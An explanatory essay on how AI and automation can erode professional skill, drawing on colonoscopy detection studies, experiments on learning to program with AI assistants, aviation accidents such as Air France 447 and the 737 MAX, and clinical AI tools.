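During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The equipment then switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors used it on some days and not on others.

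Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent of the later ones (145 of 648). In 1,000 examinations, that would mean finding adenomas in about 60 fewer patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

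The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture, or busier doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. *Augmentation or erosion* lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

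However, the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age. Advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

Three months also seems a short time for doctors averaging nearly 28 years' experience to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the software. They cite an experiment in which participants' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when detection software was running. If this explanation is right, the doctors still had the skill but had stopped using it fully.

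With the software on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. This was higher than their unaided rate in the same months but lower than the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before the software arrived. These figures give little support to one possible response to the loss of skill, which an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, summed up as "who cares if more cancer is identified". Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials may exaggerate the software's benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group may have got worse through using it on other patients.

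A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9 per cent before the software, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. The difference between the first and last rates almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent with the software and 27.2 per cent afterwards.

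Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any deskilling might be temporary. The trial also can't exclude a real loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The software didn't improve these doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

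*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with the Polish result. A Japanese hospital put detection software in half its examination rooms for three years, and its doctors worked in both kinds of room. Like the Polish doctors, they used the software throughout, yet their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas even seemed to improve. But the experience doctors ordinarily gain over three years could have hidden a loss of skill. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues agree that only large, long-term studies can settle whether such software affects patients' outcomes. For now, the Polish study is a reason to monitor unaided performance, but it is weak evidence that doctors permanently lose the skill.

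### Learning to program with AI

Never-skilling is easier to test, because researchers can assign learners to a tool at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers learn a programming library that was new to them, half with access to an AI assistant and half without. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellows programme produced the study, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The largest gap was on questions that asked why a piece of code was wrong, which test debugging, the skill an engineer most needs when checking AI-written code.

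The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could be due to chance, so on average the engineers who used AI learned less without saving much time. How they used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use, three of which preserved learning. Engineers who delegated the coding scored lowest. Those who asked for explanations, or asked conceptual questions and worked out the code themselves, did much better. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who did better may have been keener or more able learners to begin with.

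In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke objects to people treating the study as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. The engineers who had AI were not slower, and the quiz covered one library they had used for less than half an hour. The quiz is weak evidence of what a year of such work would do.

Other experiments disagree about the average effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant and found that it raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain remaining a week later. In trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that unaided performance fell by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both studies, the results varied with how people used the assistant. Contractor and Reyes's participants gained mostly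 if they used it to explain concepts, and those who had it write text for them lost their gains once it was gone. In Liu and colleagues' trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But participants in both studies chose how to use the assistant, so the type of use may not have caused these differences.

It is less clear whether such effects build up over a career. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines several years of practice records and finds that newer cohorts of learners practise in a style consistent with AI help, while established users have not changed their habits. This pattern would fit never-skilling, but the study does not claim that AI caused it.

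### Lost skills that nobody needs

Professions have always dropped skills. Few architects could now produce a full set of drawings by hand, and few lawyers could quickly search a library of printed case reports. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) gives both changes as examples of skills evolving with their tools. It argues that expertise is now moving towards "orchestration", which means directing AI systems, judging what they produce and answering for it. On this view, a professional may be responsible for work she could not have done herself.

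Their main example is Maya, an accountant with fifteen years' experience at a restaurant chain. Her managers gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a data-display program she had never used. She pasted in code from ChatGPT, but it didn't work. She made progress once she started asking ChatGPT to teach her the steps, and she checked its results against her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. When it returned figures for the whole financial year instead of the days she had asked for, she noticed at once.

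Maya can't program in the traditional sense, and she apparently didn't need to. She could direct the tool because she already knew what the revenue figures should look like. Her case supports letting people skip the programming, but it also shows how much the work depended on her knowledge of accounting. Her checks have limits, because a formula that matches the accounts this year might fail in a leap year, and she might not see that from the code. The story is also a single anonymised case from one author's consulting work.

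Rousse and Scapini acknowledge the weak point in their argument, which is that Maya learned accounting in the kind of job that AI may now be removing. They cite early findings that junior hiring is slowing in occupations exposed to AI, although economists still dispute the cause. If new accountants no longer get such jobs, it isn't clear where they would learn to recognise a plausible revenue figure.

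### A test for which skills to keep

An employer or professional body could decide which skills to keep by asking three questions about each one:

- Can the tool fail or be absent?
- If it does, is the work too urgent to wait until the tool returns?
- Does checking the tool's output draw on this skill?

A skill is worth keeping in practice if someone needs it to check the tool, or if the tool can fail, the work can't wait, and a person could act in time. The possibility of failure isn't enough by itself, because every tool can fail and every skill would then have to be kept. If an organisation has good reason to let a tool decide alone, most of its staff no longer need the skill for checking, but the few who test the tool still do.

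The test works best on narrow skills. *Mental arithmetic*, for example, covers both exact calculation and rough estimation. A nurse can safely lose the ability to do long division, because if her calculator breaks, she can pick up another within a minute. But she still needs to be able to estimate, or she will have nothing to compare the number on the screen with. Suppose a child weighs 18 kilograms and should get 15 milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram, or 270 milligrams. If the screen shows 2,700, a nurse who thinks "about 20 times 15, so roughly 300" will stop.

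*Reading a scan* passes the test in some settings because urgency alone is enough. If the software goes down, a routine mammogram can usually wait until the next day, but a brain scan for a suspected stroke can't. Doctors must rule out bleeding before they give a clot-dissolving drug, and the drug works best early. A radiologist on call must therefore be able to read that scan unaided. Radiologists who check software also need the skill for routine scans, since they can't recognise a wrong reading without forming their own view of the image. They could probably let other skills lapse, such as measuring every nodule by hand, if they can still tell when a measurement is absurd.

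*Legal research* also includes some skills that need regular practice and some that don't. A lawyer who loses access to a research tool can often use another database or wait an hour, so she has little reason to practise with printed indexes. She does need to read a judgment, work out what the court decided and tell whether it supports her argument, because that is how she checks what the tool found. She also needs this ability in court, where a judge may ask about a case and expect an immediate answer.

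### Keeping skills in practice

The most direct remedy is to schedule work without automated tools. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Aviation has used this approach the longest, and airline pilots still sometimes fly by hand.

In colonoscopy, the evidence that regular unaided work preserves skill is mixed. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, but their unaided detection fell. The Japanese doctors also alternated between aided and unaided examinations, and their unaided detection did not fall. Regular unaided work may therefore not be enough unless people also learn how well they are doing. A clinic could show each doctor her own unaided detection rate every few months.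 Patients examined without a good tool so that their doctor can practise may also get worse care.

*Forming one's own answer before seeing the tool's* avoids that problem, because every patient still gets the tool's reading. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people disliked the designs that worked best. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues improved whether they or the AI went first. Neither study measured whether the habit preserves skill over months or years.

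People may also try less hard if they know the tool will give its answer after theirs. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected computer support. A department could counter this by recording each reader's first answer and scoring it later against the confirmed diagnosis. This takes more time than scheduled unaided work, but it also gives the hospital unaided human decisions to compare with its software's.

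Simulated failures let people practise handling events they may otherwise never meet. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but fast and accurate reactions required a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She warned against making the real computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Similarly, a doctor who meets too many planted errors might begin to override the tool's correct outputs.

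A hospital could reduce that risk by mixing old cases with known answers into the day's work and revealing them as soon as the doctor has responded. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Such tests probably help with attention. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching artificial baggage images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. Planted cases make targets more common without making the tool less reliable, but they can only train people for errors that someone has thought of.

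*Delaying the tool in training* is meant mainly to prevent never-skilling and mis-skilling. A trainee who has learned to recognise a collapsed lung from confirmed cases is better able to notice when software mistakes a fold of skin for one. It is unclear how long the delay should be. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, and they showed no loss of skill after using the software. That suggests a modest amount of prior experience may be enough, but the result is uncertain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

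Rousse and Scapini oppose a long delay before trainees work with AI. They write that a novice accountant need not do every reconciliation by hand first. She should get enough basic training to recognise a normal case, and then compare the AI's output with known examples while a mentor explains what is wrong with it. They have not tested this proposal, but it addresses mis-skilling more directly than a delay does, because the mentor points out the tool's typical errors to the trainee. The learning experiments suggest a compromise in which the tool gives trainees only hints and explanations until they can pass a test without it.

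## Pilots and cockpit automation

Airlines had to start deciding earlier than hospitals which manual skills to keep. By the 1980s, automation could fly an airliner from shortly after take-off to touchdown, and much of the pilots' work had become the job Bainbridge described of watching a system and taking over when it fails. Investigators have since reconstructed, almost second by second, several flights on which pilots needed to take over but couldn't.

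### Autopilots, autothrottles and modes

An airliner's *autopilot* moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to hold a heading, an altitude or a path. The *autothrottle*, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets the engine power. The *flight management system* stores the route and calculates the turns, altitudes and speeds that the autopilot and autothrottle follow. The *flight director* draws crossbars on the main display to show where to point the nose. It doesn't move any controls, but a pilot flying by hand can follow the crossbars.

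The autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all work in *modes*, which determine their targets. In altitude mode, the autopilot holds a height. In vertical-speed mode, it holds a rate of climb or descent, even if the aircraft loses speed as a result. Short codes at the top of the display show the active modes. Pilots select many modes themselves, but the systems also change mode automatically, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude and levels off. A pilot who last read the codes a minute ago may therefore be wrong about what the aircraft will do next.

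In 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The pilots set their descent with a knob that controlled either an angle or a rate, depending on the mode. Investigators thought the crew most likely wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, which is about 850 feet a minute at approach speed, but they could not prove this. In the other mode, the same setting produced a descent of 3,300 feet a minute.

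*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight-safety department, discusses a similar mistake on Asiana Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The crew relied on the autothrottle to maintain their speed without realising that they had set it up wrongly. The pilot flying had pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which, in the mode he had selected, made the autothrottle leave them there. The aircraft slowed until it could no longer stay in the air. The automation on both flights worked as designed, and the pilots may have known what each mode did, but they apparently didn't know which one was active.

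### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, and his colleague had 6,547.

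At 2:10:05 universal time, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight controls changed from *normal law*, in which the computers keep the aircraft from stalling, to *alternate law*, which lacks that protection. An aircraft stalls when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. The engines were working normally. Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to set suitable pitch and thrust and switch off the flight directors, but neither co-pilot called for it.

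The co-pilot at the controls made large movements to level the wings and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds.

Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. It sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the co-pilot applied full power and kept raising the nose. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

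The warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The computers discard angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed falls below 60 knots, and the warning can't sound without those readings. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

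The BEA found that the crew probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings. The computers had detected the conflict between the speeds, but the cockpit messages listed only its consequences, such as the disconnected autopilot. The flight director's crossbars also disappeared and returned several times. Just before the long stall warning, they came back in vertical-speed mode with a target climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The crew never called out the change, and the co-pilot may have followed the bars because they were among the few indications that made sense to him. The BEA also suggests he feared flying too fast, or believed the aircraft could not stall, which is roughly true in normal law. These are the investigators' interpretations of his actions, since he said very little about what he was thinking.

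Autor and Manyika, following the historian David Mindell, blame the crash partly on pilots who were out of practice. Their account fits the co-pilot's record. In the previous six months he had flown 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Five minutes of hand flying at each would total less than three hours, or under 1 per cent of his flying time.

However, the BEA's findings point at least as much to never-skilling as to deskilling. Neither co-pilot had trained in manual handling at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is small. They had practised stalls in the simulator at around 10,000 feet, and they knew the warning was coming. Air France's manual covered the physics of high-altitude flight in 38 pages, but the BEA thought the climb showed that the crew had not absorbed it well enough. More hand-flown landings would have taught them little about flying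 at high altitude.

The BEA studied earlier flights that had lost airspeed readings in cruise and found that those crews had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, so this crew was not unusually careless. It recommended that pilots regularly practise flying manually near the stall, including at high altitude, and that their training include surprise. It also called for changes to the flight director and stall warning, and asked regulators to consider giving pilots a direct display of the angle of attack.

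In May 2026, a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the crash, reversing their 2023 acquittal. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court held that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform crews properly, and that Air France had failed to train and inform its pilots adequately. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

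### Software that pilots did not know about

The crew of Flight 447 did not recognise a problem for which they had a procedure. The pilots in the first Boeing 737 MAX accident had not been told about the system that was pushing their aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added this system, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it took its angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor.

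On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* quotes the head of Indonesia's transport safety committee as saying that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had included information about MCAS. According to Bellamy (2019), the committee's final report names no single cause, and its 89 findings also cover the misaligned sensor, poor reporting of earlier faults, and weak oversight of the design.

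Boeing's argument for leaving MCAS out of the manual was that pilots can't learn every function of an aircraft's software, and they already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moves when it shouldn't, which is to switch off its electric motor. On this view, they needed to know how to recognise and remedy the failure, but not what caused it. The aircraft's previous flight gives the argument some support. The same fault occurred, and the crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor and landed safely without knowing that MCAS existed.

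But the argument assumes that pilots will recognise the failure, and MCAS made that difficult. Pilots had learned to expect a stabiliser that kept moving. MCAS moved it for up to about nine seconds, stopped when the pilot corrected it with the switches on the control column, and started again five seconds later. Pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. The pilots' mental model of the older aircraft was therefore wrong for this one. The bad sensor also set off several other warnings. The earlier crew's written report left out the most important details, so the crew of Flight 610 had no warning from them either.

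A US congressional report, quoted in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, also criticised Boeing for expecting pilots to cope with a malfunction in MCAS, a system most of them had never heard of, and accused the company of hiding it from them. Democratic majority staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report, according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), but the Indonesian investigators had reached similar conclusions about the missing training.

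The second accident makes it harder to blame secrecy alone. When Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already sent airlines instructions on how to respond to such a failure. The pilots could have read about the failure, but they had not practised dealing with it. They switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, but at high speed they could not turn the stabiliser by hand against the force of the air. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the official investigation concluded that recovery was not achievable without an applicable procedure or appropriate training. US and French investigators objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to how the crew handled the aircraft, including the high engine power.

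The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once for each event, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator for its failure.

### Stepping down a level of automation

Pilots had a general rule for confusing automation well before these accidents. In a 1997 lecture, Warren Vanderburgh, a captain and instructor at American Airlines, spoke of "children of the magenta line", pilots who had come to depend on the coloured line marking the programmed route on their displays. He distinguished three levels of automation. At the highest, the flight management system guides the aircraft along the route. At the middle, the pilot dials in headings, altitudes and speeds for the autopilot. At the lowest, the pilot flies by hand.

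Vanderburgh worried about pilots who kept reprogramming the computer when they should have been flying. Suppose a controller changes the landing runway late in an approach. A pilot flying at 180 knots who looks down for one minute to enter the new route travels three nautical miles without looking where the aircraft is going. He could instead dial in the new heading within seconds and do the programming later, or leave the programming to his colleague.

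Airbus includes the same idea in its four "golden rules" for pilots:

- fly, navigate and communicate, in that order, with a suitable division of tasks;
- use the appropriate level of automation at all times;
- understand the displayed modes at all times;
- take action if things do not go as expected.

The pilot may act by stepping down from the programmed route to dialled-in targets, or from those to manual flight. Ong and colleagues similarly describe the rule as reducing the automation step by step, or disengaging it entirely, until the situation is clear again.

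The step-down rule doesn't require pilots to diagnose a fault. On Asiana 214, a pilot who noticed the falling speed could have pushed the thrust levers forward without working out why the autothrottle had left them at idle. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the crew noticed it too late.

The rule helps little when manual flight is itself the difficulty. On Flight 447 the automation had already disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had never practised it. On the 737 MAX, MCAS worked only in manual flight, so switching off the autopilot with a faulty sensor could activate the system that was causing the danger. The rule therefore depends on pilots having already practised at the lower level of automation, and on the aircraft being designed so that choosing a lower level actually reduces the automation.

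Aviation has adopted the opposite rule for impending mid-air collisions. In 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft were on a collision course above Überlingen in Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems instructed the airliner's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, but a controller told the airliner's crew to descend. They obeyed him, and 71 people died. Pilots must now normally follow the system even if a controller contradicts it. The two aircraft's systems coordinate their instructions by radio, so each has information about the other aircraft's manoeuvre that a pilot couldn't get in time. This gives pilots good reason to make chauffeur use of the tool for a few seconds.

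### Which flying skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Stephen Casner and colleagues, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

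So hand-eye skill may last longer than the knowledge of how to use it. But the experiment was small and did not follow pilots over time, so it can't show that automation caused the weaknesses. People who are prone to mind-wandering might have done worse on the mental tasks anyway.

Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reached a less reassuring conclusion about manual control in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, without a flight director, and measured how far each strayed from the radio beam to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The airline had not assigned pilots to its fleets at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap.

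The two results are compatible because a pilot can become less precise without becoming unsafe, and because Haslbeck and Hoermann's larger study could detect smaller differences. Even long-haul pilots occasionally fly an approach, but neither experiment tested a sudden loss of airspeed at 35,000 feet.

How well pilots handle an emergency depends on surprise as well as practice. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as a stall, sometimes presented as in training and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots' responses were prompt and similar in the familiar versions but slower and more varied in the unexpected ones. The BEA had already criticized the simulator training given to the crew of Flight 447 for being too predictable. An airline that tests its pilots only on a published list of exercises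 can easily overestimate how ready they are.

### Rules on manual flying

Regulators have responded mainly with simulator training. In 2014, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for national regulators, added upset training to its standards. Upsets are unintended and dangerous changes in an aircraft's attitude or speed. European airlines have had to include preventing and recovering from upsets in recurrent training since 2016. Ong and colleagues give the European requirement for simulator time as 48 hours every three years, though details differ between jurisdictions. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in manually controlled slow flight, loss of reliable airspeed, and recovery from a full stall.

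Regulators mostly address manual flying on ordinary flights through advice rather than rules. In 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a similar bulletin. The FAA's more detailed 2022 circular on flight path management is also non-binding. It advises airlines to set out when pilots should practise manual flight, and to train them in monitoring and in moving between levels of automation.

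The binding rules on recent experience count take-offs and landings, typically three of each in 90 days, rather than time spent flying manually. The more experienced co-pilot on Flight 447 had last landed an A330 in early March, so he flew the outward leg to Rio to keep his rating current. The rule worked as intended, but it didn't test the skills he would need at cruising altitude. Pilots can't easily practise manual flying at that altitude on ordinary flights, because aircraft fly close together there and the rules generally require an automatic system to hold the altitude. They therefore have to do nearly all of this practice in a simulator.

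A quota of hand-flown approaches would be easy to enforce, but it could push pilots to fly by hand when they are tired or the airspace is busy. It would also do little for the mental skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest, since a pilot can hand-fly an approach while following a map display and flight director. Airlines could address those skills more directly by having crews work out their position, fuel and next steps before looking at the computer's answer. Ong and colleagues describe a version of this in which pilots record their altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan.

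### Two ways to land in fog

Pilots can land in fog by letting the autopilot do it or by flying the approach themselves with a *head-up display*, a transparent screen in front of the windscreen that shows flight data over the view outside. Autor and Manyika use these two methods to illustrate their distinction between automation and collaboration. The display combines the aircraft's direction, pitch, power and airspeed into one picture. The pilot keeps flying, so their hands are already on the controls if the display fails during a landing.

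Autor and Manyika add that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres with head-up displays than with automatic landings, but they give no figures. Even if airlines' records show this, the comparison would be hard to interpret because the two groups of landings would also differ in wind, runway and visibility. Crews tend to choose automatic landing in fog, when the wind is usually light, and they may use a head-up display in all weathers.

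The best-known safety case for head-up displays comes from a 2009 study by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit research organisation. Its reviewers judged that the technology might have prevented or influenced about 38 per cent of nearly a thousand accidents. This estimate was made in hindsight and compares flying with the display to flying without one, not to automatic landing. But in a 1980 NASA simulator experiment, some pilots using a head-up display failed to notice another aircraft on the runway ahead, apparently because the display's symbols held their attention.

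The case for automatic landing rests on strict certification. European standards require manufacturers to show that, on average, fewer than one automatic landing in a million will touch down less than 60 metres beyond the start of the runway. Systems for the thickest fog must also be able to complete the landing after a single failure, so that a startled pilot does not have to take over in the last seconds. They often do this by using two or three autopilot channels at once. These systems handle failures much better than the autopilot on Flight 447, which handed control to the pilots when its data failed.

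Automatic landing is reliable only within its operating limits, which include a maximum crosswind. It also depends on a radio beam that guides the aircraft to the runway, and other aircraft can distort this beam. In fog, controllers keep other aircraft clear of it. In 2011, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 landed automatically at Munich in better weather, when this protection was not in force. An aircraft taking off ahead disturbed the beam, and the 777 veered off the runway. Nobody was hurt. The autopilot followed the beam correctly but had no way to detect that controllers were not protecting it, so the crew needed to know the airport's procedures.

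Whether an airline should prefer automatic landing or a head-up display therefore depends on the landing conditions. Automatic landing suits dense fog at a protected runway, where the pilot can see and contribute little. A head-up display is more useful in conditions outside the autopilot's limits, and it gives the pilot practice on every approach.

### How EASA classifies AI

EASA has used a similar division of work to classify AI in aviation. Its guidance sets out three levels, each with two parts.

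| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions that the person directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the person when needed | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

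The operator's job becomes harder from level 2B on, because they supervise decisions the system has already begun to carry out, and by level 3B there is no operator. Like the older scales of automation, the levels don't measure how well the person understands the system. EASA's guidance partly addresses this by adding requirements on explanations and human factors. Its detailed work so far has concentrated on levels 1 and 2, where a person keeps at least some authority.

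The agency has also surveyed people who would work with such systems. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports how aviation professionals rated eight imagined uses of AI for comfort, trust and acceptance. The scenarios included support for pilots in a go-around (when a crew abandons a landing and climbs away), monitoring of physiological data, aircraft maintenance and deskilling. On average, respondents had no clear opinion on any of the eight, but they clearly wanted regulation in every case, with EASA as the main overseer.

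Two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use, but this is a weak measure of opposition. If only 13 per cent had rejected each use, and each person's answers were independent, about 67 per cent would still have rejected at least one. Their reasons are more informative. They questioned how well the systems would perform and whether anyone had properly defined the conditions for using them, and they wanted human oversight and a demonstration of safety. Berlenga also lists threats to the profession among the objections. Better evidence could settle many of these concerns, which are about operating limits and validation, but a fear of losing one's job would remain however well the system worked.

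### One pilot in the cockpit

The most disputed proposal is to fly with fewer pilots. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, a long-haul aircraft would carry two pilots, but only one would be at the controls during cruise while the other rested. *Single-pilot operations* would put only one pilot on board. Manufacturers and pilots' unions both have a financial interest in the outcome. Manufacturers point to lower costs and to automation that already does most of the work in cruise. The unions argue that a second pilot catches errors and takes over if the first falls ill.

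In 2025, a group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre completed a study for EASA of flying with a single pilot during cruise. It concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as flying with two. The concerns included a pilot becoming incapacitated or falling asleep, the loss of cross-checking, and *sleep inertia*, the grogginess that follows waking. EASA has since shifted its focus to cockpit technology that might make two-pilot flights safer. US airline rules still require at least two pilots.

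Flight 447 is evidence both for and against the value of a second pilot in the cockpit. The co-pilots first called the captain 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and he arrived about 50 seconds later, when the aircraft was already in a deep stall. A resting colleague would probably come too late to help with a failure of that kind, and might be barely awake. But the second co-pilot was there from the start, noticed the climb and asked for a descent, and the aircraft still crashed. A second pilot adds safety only if both pilots understand the problem correctly, and the BEA found that this crew's cooperation had broken down within a minute.

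Automation is better at taking over from an incapacitated pilot than from a confused one. Garmin sells an emergency system that can choose an airport, inform controllers and land a small aircraft without help. In December 2025, it landed a turboprop in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure, its first use from start to finish in a real emergency. The two pilots on board were conscious and chose to leave it on. A manufacturer would have to show that such a system for a large airliner works even when the airspeed readings are wrong, because the A330's autopilot disconnected in those conditions.

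## Doctors and clinical AI

A hospital doctor may use half a dozen tools from different makers in one shift, and some leave far more for the doctor to decide than others. Airlines, by contrast, train pilots on one type of aircraft at a time, with a procedure for each known failure.

| Tool | Who decides | What the doctor can check | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous eye screening | The software decides whom to refer | Whether the patient belongs to the group the makers tested, but rarely the reading of the photographs | A few minutes |
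| Software that sorts mammograms | The software decides how many radiologists read each one, and they decide whom to recall | The whole image | As long as an ordinary reading |
| Sepsis alert | The doctor | The patient, at the bedside | Minutes, often during other work |
| Long-term risk score | The doctor and the patient | The inputs, and sometimes the formula | Days or weeks |
| Language model that advises | The doctor | The facts of the case and any sources cited | What is left of the appointment |
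| Language model that writes notes | The doctor, who signs | Her own memory of the conversation | A minute or two per note |

### Eye screening without an eye specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. It can blind people who have noticed nothing wrong, and treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. The IDx-DR software allows a family doctor's clinic to do the examination. A member of staff photographs both eyes and uploads the pictures, which no clinician has to read. Within minutes, according to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018), the software recommends seeing a specialist if it detects more than mild retinopathy, or another test in a year if it does not.

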